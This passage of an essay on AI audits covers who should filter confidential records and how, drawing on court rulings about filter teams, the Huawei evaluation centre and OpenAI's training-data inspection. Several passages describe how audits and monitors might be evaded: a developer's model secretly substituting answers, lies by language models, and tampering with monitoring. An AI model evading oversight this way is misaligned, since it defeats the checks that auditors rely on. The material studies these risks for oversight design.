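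The missing violations are easier to find among the withheld conversations. If the filter team withheld 50,000 conversations, about one in 830 is a violation, compared with one in 24,000 of those it released. A filter team member who read a random 2,500 withheld conversations would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. The team could then tell the auditors how many violations it found without showing them any of the conversations.

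The size of the error depends on how strongly the protected details are correlated with the violations. The correlation is very strong in an audit of medical advice, because people who ask about doses tend to describe their illnesses. If the auditors were checking whether the chatbot writes faulty software, a filter for health details would remove few of the relevant conversations.

### Assurance levels and clean teams

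How much filtering is acceptable also depends on how much readers want to rely on the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for telling readers how confident the auditors are and what they could not rule out.

| Level | Length and typical access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and a little internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
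| 2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, parts of the training data, decision records and staff interviews | Problems in records outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and training data, with authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

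They recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 later that year, if serious investment began soon. They roughly estimate that costs range from $300,000 for the simplest audit to several million dollars a year at the top two levels.

Filtering does little harm at level 1, where auditors mostly test the model and take the company's word for the rest. It is a bigger problem at level 2, where auditors can truthfully say that a company followed its procedure for a particular release, but assume the records they sampled are representative. A filter that removes 60 of 100 violations makes that assumption false, even if nobody at the company means to deceive them. At level 3, auditors have authority to examine anything, which is hard to reconcile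 with a filter team that can refuse them a record.

Brundage and colleagues borrow the "clean room" and the "clean team" from company mergers to handle secrets that auditors need but should not spread. A clean room is an isolated space, physical or digital, for analyzing sensitive information. A clean team works with that information but stays out of decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. If two pump makers plan to merge, for example, their sales staff should not see each other's prices, because the deal might fall through and leave the companies as rivals. A clean team could study both price lists and tell the executives only how much the merged company would save.

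A clean team suits the harder audit questions better than a filter team because it uses the protected record to work out an answer. In an AI audit, two members might study the training data recipe on the developer's premises and tell their colleagues only whether the data includes pirated books. The colleagues would have to trust a conclusion they could not check, and the two members would still remember the recipe if they later worked for a competitor.

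### No judge, a looser label and no seized copy

A voluntary audit has no judge to settle disputes over documents, and Charnock and colleagues mention that a contract could let the developer withdraw before the auditors publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards allow. This gives auditors some leverage, but only if readers learn of the refusal. Some audits are no longer voluntary. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with its safety requirements.

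"Trade secret" is also a looser category than privilege. A judge can check whether a message went to a lawyer and asked for legal advice. It is harder for an outsider to decide whether a technical detail would help a rival, and the answer may depend on what else the rival knows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) notes that sharing a small subset of a model's weights is unlikely to be a serious risk, but sharing certain calculations made with the weights may allow someone to reconstruct the model. The paper suggests a process for ruling on a developer's objections to particular requests.

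A contract can broaden what counts as confidential even further. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days to investigate the Hugging Face incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the researchers' report. That could cover almost everything an investigator learns inside a company, whether or not a rival could use it.

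The developer also holds the records throughout the audit. Agents copied Okafor's whole laptop before anyone filtered it, so the company could no longer delete an e-mail from the government's copy. In an audit, though, a filter team can list only what the developer gives it. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* warns that protecting the owner may mean limiting auditors to the data the owner is willing to share. Records can also disappear without bad intent. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes a hypothetical audit finding in which a company's routine deletion schedule erased key data before an incident investigation started.

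Auditors can reduce this risk by fixing the set of records before filtering begins and drawing the random sample themselves. Brundage and colleagues also recommend comparing internal documents with public ones and giving employees a protected way to report omissions. These checks may reveal that records are missing, but they cannot restore a conversation the company has deleted.

### When more data can replace deeper access

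If a developer refuses to show auditors the inside of a model, the auditors might accept more queries or computing power instead. Goyal and colleagues tested whether this exchange works by training small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job with different combinations of access, data and computing power. Access ranged from the audited model's final answers alone to its hidden layers, where the intermediate calculations take place. Data meant the number of queries or transcripts, and the size of the probe represented computing power. The researchers ran each combination 64 times and mapped which ones produced equally good audits.

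More data was a good substitute for deeper access in a fairness audit. For each of 1,650 small models, the probes estimated how far the average prediction differed between two groups of people. With reasonably large probes, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the models' answers, which the auditor can already see.

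The exchange failed when the developer might be cheating. In this test, the developer of a small model sometimes replaced its answer to a query with its answer to a different one. The researchers scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the final answers stayed at about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Including the numerical score behind each answer raised the result by 0.08 on average, and including the hidden layers raised it by about another 0.11. If a developer has a reason to substitute answers, offering more queries helps little unless the auditor also has some view of the model's internals.

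The results for detecting lies were mixed. The researchers used four large language models and scored the probes on the same scale. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with both the 3,000 transcripts and the layer. Thirty times as many transcripts therefore did not quite make up for the missing layer. But these probes were trained and tested on the same kind of lie. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new kinds, and adding transcripts often made it worse.

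Two of the three tests used very small models, and in all three the researchers knew the right answers, which real auditors do not. Goyal and colleagues say their method could extend to logs and internal documents, but they have not tested it on either. New queries show how a model behaves now, so they cannot replace a conversation that a filter team removed from last year's logs.

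## Choose who does the filtering

Whoever filters the records reads all of them and decides which ones the auditors never see. American courts have given this job to the owner of the documents, a separate team inside the government office that wants them, a neutral outsider, and a judge. In an AI audit, the equivalents are the developer, a separate unit of the audit firm, an independent contractor, and a regulator or court. The rulings show how each choice can go wrong, but they don't settle which is best.

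### The owner of the data

A company's own lawyers know which names and projects are sensitive, and letting them read its files reveals nothing to outsiders. In law, "first review" is the right to inspect documents and mark what is protected before anyone else reads them. In 2006, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether the person who claims a privilege should have that right.

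In *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, a grand jury in Michigan subpoenaed a company's files, and a man named Winget claimed that his own privilege, rather than the company's, covered some of them. District Judge Borman ordered that documents mentioning lawyers go to a government filter team and then to the court for a final decision. Chief Judge Boggs (2006) reversed him on appeal. Boggs expected government lawyers to take a narrower view of privilege than Winget's lawyers would, and he saw no way to catch their mistakes, because Winget could contest only the documents that the team flagged. If the team failed to flag a privileged letter, prosecutors would receive it and Winget might never find out.

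According to WilmerHale's *Privilege Standing Committee Update*, the government wanted its own team to do the review because grand jury investigations are secret. The court decided that the privilege mattered more. The law firm note *6th Circuit Rejects "Taint Team" For Privilege Screens On Grand Jury Subpoenas* (Cahill, 2006) points out that the court still had a special master sort the documents before Winget got any of them. Those that could not be privileged went to the government, and Winget's lawyers reviewed the rest.

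Steptoe's *DOJ Taint Teams Pose Privilege Risks For Defendants* overstates the ruling by describing it as a categorical rejection of filter teams. The company still had its files, so the court could protect the privilege by keeping the government away from them until Winget had finished reviewing them. Boggs accepted that a filter team can be a sensible precaution once agents have seized the documents.

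In 2021 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, approved a protocol that let the owners of seized documents review them before the filter team did. Agents had searched the Miami offices of a group of companies and taken papers that belonged to an in-house lawyer. The magistrate judge changed the government's protocol so that the owners would first list what they considered privileged, and the filter team could then challenge the entries. Nothing on the list could reach the case team unless the owners agreed or a court ordered it. The owners still appealed, because they wanted no government lawyer to read the listed documents at all.

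Under this arrangement, the owner makes the first claims about which files are protected, but those claims aren't final. It works because the government has a full copy of the files, so the filter team can check a doubtful claim against the document itself. A developer that filters its own records usually faces no such check. Suppose the company in the heart-medicine case removes 400 conversations as private health data, including the six in which its chatbot recommended dangerous doses. The auditors would find nothing wrong in the remaining logs, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it had removed the six to protect its users' privacy or to hide the chatbot's mistakes.

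Winget claimed a privilege in documents that the company held, and a developer that stores users' conversations is in that company's position. It can't ask 50,000 users to review their own chats, so it has to decide for them what is private, and its interests differ from theirs. It may be too protective of a conversation that embarrasses the developer and careless with one that embarrasses only the user. It therefore makes the most sense for the developer to review material first when the secrets are its own, especially its lawyers' advice, because showing that advice to an outsider may waive the privilege.

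### A separate unit of the investigating body

Prosecutors have practical reasons to prefer their own filter teams. Government lawyers can start as soon as the agents return with the files, and nobody has to hire an outsider. The suspect also doesn't learn which documents interest the investigators. Steptoe notes that the Justice Manual recommends sending non-privileged documents to the defendant only when this will not obstruct the investigation. This protects secrecy, but a defendant cannot dispute the release of a document without knowing about it, which is the problem that worried Boggs.

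Most courts have found these reasons good enough. The law firm McGuireWoods (2006) noted after the Sixth Circuit's ruling that most courts had ruled the other way. Another update from WilmerHale describes a court that knew of the ruling and still approved a filter team for an investigation into detainee suicides. It found the procedure reasonably related to the prison's interest in investigating the deaths and preventing further disruption. In 2015 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey, accepted a filter team in principle for a congressman's e-mails, but added that a court can always require a special master or review the documents itself.

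The law firm BCLP objects that Justice Department employees and FBI agents are "by no means disinterested parties", even if they have no connection to the case. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and three other states, took this objection seriously in 2019.

The case began with a search of a Baltimore law firm. Investigators suspected one of its lawyers of helping a client obstruct an investigation. According to vLex's *United States v. Seal*, fifteen tax and drug agents, all members of the filter team, spent six hours in the firm's offices and copied the lawyer's phone and computer. According to Judge King's opinion for the court, the lawyer's inbox held about 37,000 e-mails, of which 62 came from the client or contained the client's surname. The sent folder held about 15,000, of which 54 went to the client or mentioned the name. Only 116 of roughly 52,000 e-mails,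 or about 0.2%, had an obvious link to the client under investigation.

Many of the others concerned the firm's other clients, including some whom the same prosecutors' office was investigating or prosecuting. The filter lawyers would have read confidential defense papers from their own colleagues' cases. They could also have sent documents they considered non-privileged to the case team without asking the firm or a judge.

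Georgetown Law's *In re Search Warrant Issued June 13, 2019* summarizes the court's reasons for stopping the review. Deciding what is privileged is a judge's job, but the magistrate judge had given it to the executive branch. The magistrate judge had also heard only from the government and had approved the team before the search, when no one knew what the agents would take. The arrangement also disregarded the principles that protect the lawyer-client relationship. The court ordered the magistrate judge, or a special master, to review the files instead. According to the defense lawyers' magazine For the Defense, a jury later acquitted Treem, the lawyer whose files the agents had taken, and convicted the client, Ravenell.

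The Baltimore ruling did not end the practice, even for law offices. Two years later, the Eleventh Circuit distinguished its own case from the Baltimore one because the Miami owners reviewed the documents first and the filter team could not release disputed documents without approval from the owners or a court. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the law after the ruling as "in flux".

An audit firm could copy the government's model by assigning some of its own staff to a separate filter unit. This would be fast, and the unit would know what the audit needed. But the unit would share the firm's interests, which could lead it to release too much or too little. A nonprofit that built its reputation on exposing safety failures might be too quick to release a trade secret that made its findings more convincing. A commercial firm hoping for next year's contract might withhold too much, and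 the developer would have no reason to complain.

The Baltimore figures also suggest that the share of relevant records can help estimate how much independence an audit needs. If most of the records are relevant to the audit question, the audit team has a reason to see most of them anyway, so it matters less who filters. But if a team reads 50,000 private conversations to find 100 relevant ones, it also reads 49,900 irrelevant ones. The users in those conversations have a stronger claim to a reader with no stake in the result.

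### A judge: the Natanson case

A January 2026 search of *Washington Post* reporter Hannah Natanson's home renewed the dispute over the Baltimore ruling. Natanson covers the federal workforce, and during 2025 she had gathered almost 1,200 confidential sources at more than 120 agencies. Prosecutors had just charged Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor, with unlawfully keeping national defense information. They believed he had sent Natanson classified material through the messaging app Signal and that the two had set their messages to disappear after a day.

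Magistrate Judge William Porter twice rejected the proposed search warrant, partly because it seemed to cover Natanson's other sources. After more drafts, he signed one limited to records from or about Perez-Lugones since October 1, 2025. FBI agents arrived at 6:05 the next morning, January 14, and took two laptops, a phone, a portable drive, a recorder and an exercise watch. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026), the Justice Department had never before raided a journalist's home in a national security leak investigation.

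The *Post* asked the government to return the devices and let the newspaper respond to a subpoena by finding the relevant records itself. The government refused, and on January 21 the *Post* and Natanson went to court. Porter ordered the government to preserve the data but not read it. The government then proposed a filter team that included experts in recognizing national security information. The team would set aside anything privileged, protected or outside the warrant, and send the rest to the prosecutors.

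Porter rejected this on February 24 in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026). Borrowing a phrase from Boggs, Porter compared the plan to leaving "the government's fox in charge of the Washington Post's henhouse". The government had acknowledged having grounds to obtain only a small fraction of what it took. It was also running a broad campaign to find employees who talked to the press, so its filter team would be reading the names of people its own employer was looking for.

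A promise to ignore everything outside the warrant might have eased that concern. Under the "plain view" doctrine, officers who come across evidence of another crime during a lawful search may be able to use it. Porter had asked at a hearing whether the government would give up this right if he let it review the files, and it had refused.

The government had also damaged its credibility. Its warrant application did not mention the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which forbids most searches for journalists' unpublished work. Porter admitted he had not known of the law, and noted that this was one of 46 warrants the government had requested that week. But he faulted the government's lawyers for not raising it and wrote that, if they had, he might have told them to use a subpoena instead.

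He did not let the *Post* filter the files either. If they contained classified material, he could not return them unchecked and rely on the newspaper to pick out what the government needed. He decided to review them himself, under a process he would work out with both sides. Natanson would get back all information outside the warrant, and he left the return of the devices for later.

The government objected on March 10. In its *Reply in Support of Objections to Magistrate Judge's Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), it argued that a judge might miss classified material. If Natanson had e-mailed her editor a few lines from an unnamed source, for example, a judge would not know that the source was Perez-Lugones or that the lines were classified, and might return them to her. The government also argued that a judge who searched the files would become part of the search party, that the review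 could expose classified information, and that finding a suitable place and software would be difficult.

District Judge Anthony Trenga upheld Porter's decision on May 4, in his own *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). He wrote that Porter had taken no part in seizing the devices, so reviewing their contents did not make him an investigator. He added that courts often handle classified documents and that the government would face much the same practical difficulties. The government could help Porter recognize the relevant records by proposing search terms, including confidential ones that only the judge would see. Trenga thought the devices might hold only a handful of relevant documents among more than a thousand irrelevant ones. He also held that the Privacy Protection Act barred the government from searching the protected material in this case.

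Neither the Reporters Committee's timeline nor the list of filings kept by NACDL, an association of defense lawyers (*In the Matter of the Search of the Real Property and Premises*, 2026), shows a later ruling. It is unclear whether Porter has finished his review or Natanson has her devices back. In November 2026 the Fourth Circuit ruled in a separate leak investigation, in which prosecutors wanted 18 months of records showing whom journalists had messaged on LinkedIn. *Reagan judge delivers stinging rebuke over Trump DOJ's secret records grab* (Yemi, 2026) reports that the court ordered much tighter limits on what the government could see. That ruling is about how much investigators may collect rather than who filters it, but collecting less also leaves less to filter.

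The Natanson rulings suggest asking what else the employer of any proposed filter in an AI audit could do with the irrelevant records. A government institute might be a good judge of a model's cyberattack skills, but users would have reason to worry about it reading their chats if another agency wanted to know who had asked about immigration or abortion. A consultancy that also builds AI systems could profit from a rival's training recipe. Such an employer would need to agree in advance not to use anything outside the scope of the audit, a commitment the government refused to make for Natanson's files.

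A judge has no such interest, but a voluntary audit has no judge. The nearest substitute is a regulator such as the European Commission, which can also fine the developer, so it would be filtering evidence for its own case. Trenga's reasoning suggests a partial remedy, which is to keep the officials who filter the records from deciding what to demand or whether to penalize the developer.

Expertise is a harder problem. A judge who cannot recognize a classified sentence would also struggle to see why one number in a training configuration is worth millions to a competitor. The court took confidential search terms from the side that knew the subject, and the same approach could help here. The developer could tell the filter, but not the audit team, which project names and settings are sensitive. However, a developer could abuse this by listing terms that appear in every embarrassing document,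 so someone would need to check the list.

### A neutral third party

Special masters are meant to be as neutral as a judge but have more time for the work. The best-known recent example followed the search of the office, home and hotel room of Michael Cohen, then President Trump's personal lawyer, on April 9, 2018. Prosecutors in Manhattan planned to use a filter team, but Cohen and Trump wanted their own lawyers to review the files first. Judge Kimba Wood said she trusted the prosecutors but thought a special master could make the process look fairer. The prosecutors dropped their opposition, and later that month she appointed Barbara Jones, a retired federal judge.

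Lawyers for Cohen, Trump and the Trump Organization marked the files they considered privileged, and Jones assessed each claim. By the end of May the lawyers had received about 3.7 million files and reviewed about 1.3 million. Wood set a deadline in June and warned that a government filter team would take over whatever they had not finished. In early June Jones reported that she had found 162 of the first 292,000 or so items wholly or partly privileged, about one in 1,800. She completed the review in August, roughly four months after the search, and Cohen pleaded guilty to eight federal charges that month. The government and Cohen's side shared her fees.

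Four months is quick for millions of files, and the deadline probably helped. Without it, the lawyers marking documents would have had good reason to work slowly, because the prosecutors could not use a file until someone cleared it. An AI developer that reviews the data before the auditors do has the same incentive to delay, especially if the audit is supposed to finish before the developer releases a model.

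In *The Fox Guarding the Henhouse*, Podgor and Metcalf (2023) compare Cohen's case with those of the lawyers Rudy Giuliani and Michael Avenatti and find that the approach is inconsistent and largely controlled by the government. Prosecutors themselves asked for a special master to review Giuliani's devices in 2021, but they used a filter team for Avenatti's. An AI developer could have similar control if it chose the filter separately for each audit. It might accept a strict outsider when it expected a clean result and insist on its own staff when it did not. Choosing the filter before anyone knows the audit question would prevent this.

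Jones was well suited to her task because, as a retired judge, she knew privilege law. An AI audit needs people who can tell a valuable training method from a routine one, and many of them work for AI developers, have done so in the past, or want to. A neutral filter may therefore need a privacy lawyer and a machine-learning engineer who has agreed not to join a competitor for some time. In a voluntary audit, the developer will probably provide most of the filter's funding.

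### When the audited company pays

Britain tested a similar arrangement with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Oxfordshire, where engineers examined its products for weaknesses before and during their use in British networks. Huawei owned the centre and paid the engineers, but they held British security clearances and could read source code that the company showed to few outsiders. From 2014, an Oversight Board led by a senior British cybersecurity official supervised the centre and published yearly reports. The government's cybersecurity experts helped choose who ran it, and an outside accounting firm checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering.

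The Oversight Board's 2019 report shows that people on a company's payroll can produce findings that hurt it. The accountants had no serious concerns about the centre's independence, and the engineers found significant new faults in how Huawei wrote its software. The board could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks, and it reported that Huawei had made no material progress on problems from the previous year.

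The centre had more trouble proving that it was examining the right code. Its engineers could read the source code Huawei gave them, but for most products they could not confirm that it compiled into exactly the software running in the networks. An AI audit could fail in the same way, even with an honest and competent filter, if the logs or training files came from a model other than the one being audited.

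The British government also had leverage that few AI auditors have. It could keep Huawei out of the country's networks, so Huawei had good reason to keep paying for a centre that criticized it. A developer that volunteers for an audit can decline to renew the contract, so payment by the developer threatens an auditor's independence more when no law requires the audit.

Anthropic is now trying a different arrangement with the consulting company Accenture. In September, it announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside Anthropic, as METR did in March. They will test models and safeguards and can follow decisions as staff make them. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are still no standards for what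 such evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

These evaluators are an audit team, not a filter team, because they will read internal material to judge it. But their position shows how hard it is to find an outsider with no stake in the result. Nine months earlier, Anthropic and Accenture had announced a business group built around Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt AI, so a finding that Claude was unsafe could cost it business. A separate filter unit inside Accenture would have the same conflict, because it would belong to the same company.

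The partnership may still produce good evaluations. Accenture has a reputation to protect, and its staff can learn things that an outsider with a few weeks of limited access would miss. Judging by the Huawei centre, the results would be easier to trust with a supervisory board that neither company controls, a yearly check on the evaluators' independence and a published report.

### Matching the filter to the record

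An audit can use different filters for different kinds of data. The developer's lawyers should usually remove and list their own privileged advice. A neutral party is a better choice for users' conversations, since both the developer and the auditors may gain from a wrong decision. The Eleventh Circuit's arrangement adapts well to trade secrets. By a fixed deadline, the developer marks what it considers secret, and a neutral engineer with access to the full record checks those claims. Using a separate unit of the audit firm is a reasonable way to save money when the records are not very sensitive and most of them are relevant.

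The table compares the four choices. The AI audit is voluntary in every row except the last, which assumes that a court or regulator has legal authority over the developer.

| Who filters | Independence | Expertise | Cost | Speed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Very low | Highest on its own secrets; weaker on what the audit needs | Low for the auditors; staff time for the developer | Fast if it cooperates; needs a deadline | It hides evidence as "confidential" |
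| Separate unit of the audit firm | Low to moderate | Good on the audit question; may miss the developer's secrets | Moderate | Fast | It favors its employer, by releasing too much or by protecting a client |
| Neutral third party | High if neither side controls its appointment or pay | Depends on whom it hires; few engineers have no ties to developers | High | Weeks to months | It depends on the developer's money, or lacks the skill to judge technical claims |
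| Court or regulator | High for a court; lower for a regulator that also investigates | Strong on law; weak on AI unless experts help | Mostly public money, plus each side's lawyers | Often slow | It has too little time or technical knowledge, or filters evidence for its own case |

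## Write the protocol before anyone opens a file

Once the developer and the auditors have chosen a filter, they need to write down how the work will go before anyone opens a file. Afterwards, each side will know which rules would help it. For example, a developer that has just found six embarrassing conversations has a reason to argue for a definition of personal data broad enough to withhold them.

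Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use standard terms of engagement, partly so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Until such terms exist, court orders are probably the best source of wording, because they are public and lawyers on both sides have already argued over what they mean.

### How protective orders guard source code

Companies in American lawsuits often have to show valuable secrets to an opponent. A protective order sets out who may read them and how. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York signed one in March 2025 for the New York authors' lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. That order, the *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), has three main levels of secrecy: confidential, attorneys' eyes only, and source code.

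"Attorneys' eyes only" usually means that the opponent's lawyers and outside experts may read a document, but the opponent's managers and engineers may not. A company can then sue a rival without its own product team learning the rival's methods. The New York order is a little looser and also admits named in-house lawyers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. A party may use the label only if disclosure would create a substantial risk of serious harm that milder measures could not prevent. The other side can challenge the label at any time. In an AI audit, the equivalent rule would admit a few named auditors and exclude the rest of their firm, especially colleagues who advise other AI companies.

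The rules for source code are stricter. The owner puts the code on a computer with no network connection, in its own offices or its lawyers' offices. Visitors leave their phones, cameras and drives outside. They may write down the names of functions and variables, but no lines of code. The owner may watch them from outside the room, for example through a window, but only to check that they aren't copying code.

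The opponent may print up to 50 consecutive pages of the code if it needs them for court papers, and the owner can object to the amount. Readers must keep the pages locked up and deliver them by hand or courier, never over a network. Only outside lawyers and up to three outside experts may see the code, with each expert and their support staff counted as one person.

The order also restricts who can serve as an expert. Before showing an expert the code, the lawyers must check that the expert has never worked or consulted for a direct competitor of the code's owner and does not expect to. A "direct competitor" is any company that develops AI models, tools or services to sell or offer to the public. If an expert fails this test, the lawyers can name the expert to the owner and explain the problem. The owner then has ten days to ask the court to block the disclosure.

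Patent lawsuits often go further with a "prosecution bar", which forbids people who have read a rival's technical secrets from helping to write patent applications in the same field, commonly for two years. Even after returning the documents, someone who has studied a rival's chip design might draft a patent that covers it, without meaning to use what they learned.

### The inspection of OpenAI's training data

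*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Two months later it asked OpenAI for documents showing which of its articles were in the training data. OpenAI offered to let the newspaper's lawyers search the data themselves. The News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers that includes the *Times*, say OpenAI's lawyer told the court in September 2024 that the company did not have tools to search the data efficiently. OpenAI proposed a room in San Francisco with laptops for the publishers to use, an arrangement Wang called a "sandbox".

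Authors who had sued OpenAI in California agreed to similar terms that month. They would sign a non-disclosure agreement and a visitors' log, then use a computer without internet access at OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024). Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a magistrate judge adopted the agreement.

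*Stipulation and Order re* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024), dated October 4, sets out the terms for the New York publishers. Inspections took place on business days from 8:30 to 5:00, with five days' notice. The publishers had to name each reader five business days ahead, and readers showed photo identification and signed in and out. The data was labeled attorneys' eyes only. Unlike the computer in the California agreement, the laptop was networked to the machine that held the data. If given notice, OpenAI had to make a reasonable effort to let searches run day and night.

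OpenAI supplied a directory of the data and basic search tools. The publishers could request more software at their own expense with seven days' notice, and OpenAI could not unreasonably refuse. The publishers could not copy training data into their notes, but they could record the number of matches, file sizes and match scores. To take an extract away, they saved it and a record of its exact location in a folder called "Print Request". OpenAI then had seven business days to hand it over or object. Microsoft later agreed to almost identical terms for its own data in *Stipulation and Order re* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025).

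In a joint letter to Wang on November 1, the News Plaintiffs said their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days on the inspection and were "nowhere near done". They had found millions of their works, but they counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week alone. They complained that OpenAI had refused or delayed some software and shut down searches that were still running. They wanted the court to make OpenAI identify the works itself.

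In the same letter, OpenAI said it had organized several hundred terabytes of text for the publishers, built a powerful virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on a larger one) and installed hundreds of software tools. It said other plaintiffs' inspections had gone smoothly and blamed the disruptions on the publishers' consultants. According to OpenAI, the consultants had overwhelmed the file system with malformed searches and requested software to edit maps and audio, as well as some programs that did not exist. OpenAI added that the data had been available since early June, under terms much like those the publishers accepted in October.

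The publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching since November 1, according to the news report *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)*. On November 14, OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the publishers' two virtual machines. MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* quotes the publishers' letter about the erasure. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but not the folder structure or file names, so the publishers could no longer tell where OpenAI had used their articles and had to redo a week's work. They said they had no reason to believe the erasure was intentional.

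OpenAI denied deleting any evidence. Its lawyers replied on November 22 that the publishers had requested a change to the machine's configuration, and that this change had removed the folders and some file names from a drive meant only for temporary storage. Even on the publishers' account, the training data survived, but they lost their record of what they had found in it, which was stored on a machine that OpenAI controlled.

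The publishers spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. The California authors got more than searches in early 2025, when their judge ordered OpenAI to hand over one complete dataset, called English Colang, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). The judge let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical details secret and told the parties to file an updated security plan under seal.

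In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI. They say that by the time OpenAI set up the inspection, it had already searched for their content in an internal effort called Project Giraffe. They also say it handed over its own searches of the training data nine months after telling the court it could not do them. They say they did not learn how much OpenAI could search until its witness testified for a second time in April 2026. Among other penalties, they want OpenAI to pay for the time their lawyers and experts spent in the sandbox. The motion also covers a dispute over ChatGPT's stored conversations.

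This is one side's account, and the public version has many passages blacked out. In August, OpenAI answered that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), and pointed to the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that OpenAI also called the disputed conduct routine for this kind of lawsuit. It is unclear whether the court has ruled on the motion. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a decision on the main copyright claims, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

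### Nine clauses and sample wording

The publishers had a judge, experienced lawyers and a detailed order, but still lost weeks to broken searches. Auditors without a judge need a contract that deals with these problems in advance. The sample wording here assumes the contract names a referee to settle disputes.

The first clause sets the scope and the audit questions. Narrow questions protect the developer from a search through everything its staff wrote, and they help the filter team identify which records matter. But auditors often don't know what to ask until they start reading, so they need a way to add questions. The dispute over Project Giraffe suggests adding a declaration about search tools. If the publishers are right, they spent months on searches that OpenAI could have run for them.

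> The audit team answers the questions in Annex A. It may make a written request for further records if something it has read gives it a specific reason to. Before Day 1, the developer lists every tool it has for searching these records and every search it has already run on the same subject.

The protocol then has to specify who may read the confidential data and who may not. Listing roles, such as "two engineers", makes it easy to replace someone who falls ill, but listing names is worth the extra trouble because it lets the developer check for conflicts of interest and makes it clear who is responsible for a leak. Assistants should count too, since a rule that treats an expert and ten staff as one person does little to limit how many people read the data.

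> Only the people named in Annex B may read the records, and assistants count as readers. Nobody may serve on both teams or supervise someone on the other team. A replacement needs three working days' written notice.

The order of review has to balance the risk of waiver against the risk that the developer's lawyers remove evidence. The lawyers should still go first, but the auditors can limit the risk of removal by choosing their sample from a numbered index before the lawyers start, so that every missing number needs an explanation.

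The audit team chooses its sample from a numbered index. The developer's lawyers then remove any legal advice and list what they removed. The filter team screens the rest, and the audit team reads what the filter team releases.

The protocol needs a default for records that are hard to classify. Withholding them is the cautious choice, since nobody can undo a release, but it gives a developer a reason to raise doubts about everything. In the New York inspection, OpenAI's data kept its secrecy label during any dispute over the label, and the lawyers could keep reading it. That rule suits trade secrets, because a few readers who have promised secrecy do limited harm, but it doesn't suit a conversation in which a man mentions his wife's depression, where any unnecessary reader adds to the harm.

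> The filter team withholds a doubtful item about someone's private life until the referee rules. While a ruling on a doubtful trade secret is pending, two named auditors may read it on the locked computer but may not take extracts.

A filter team that doesn't know what the auditors are looking for may black out a detail they need. But if an auditor asks whether the withheld material contains anything interesting, even a "yes" reveals something about it. So it is safer for information to flow mostly towards the filter team, as it does in government reviews.

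> The audit team may send the filter team questions and instructions. The filter team replies only in writing, through its lead, and keeps every message.

Rules on notes and copies can easily be too strict. A ban on all notes would protect the developer best, but the auditors could not support their findings. OpenAI's terms sensibly allowed counts and scores but no copied text. The developer should not see the auditors' search terms, because these show what the auditors suspect. The auditors also need a backup of their work, given what happened in November 2024.

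Auditors may note counts, dates, record numbers and their own conclusions, but may not copy protected text. The developer may not read their notes or searches. Nobody may change the computer's settings without the lead auditor's written consent and a fresh backup.

Litigation deadlines are too long for most audits. Under OpenAI's terms, naming a new reader and then waiting for one extract could take 12 business days, more than half of the 22 or so in a 30-day audit. But short deadlines put pressure on the developer's staff, who have other work, and careless screening can expose someone's secrets. Making delays visible and stopping the developer from gaining by them is more useful than shortening the deadlines.

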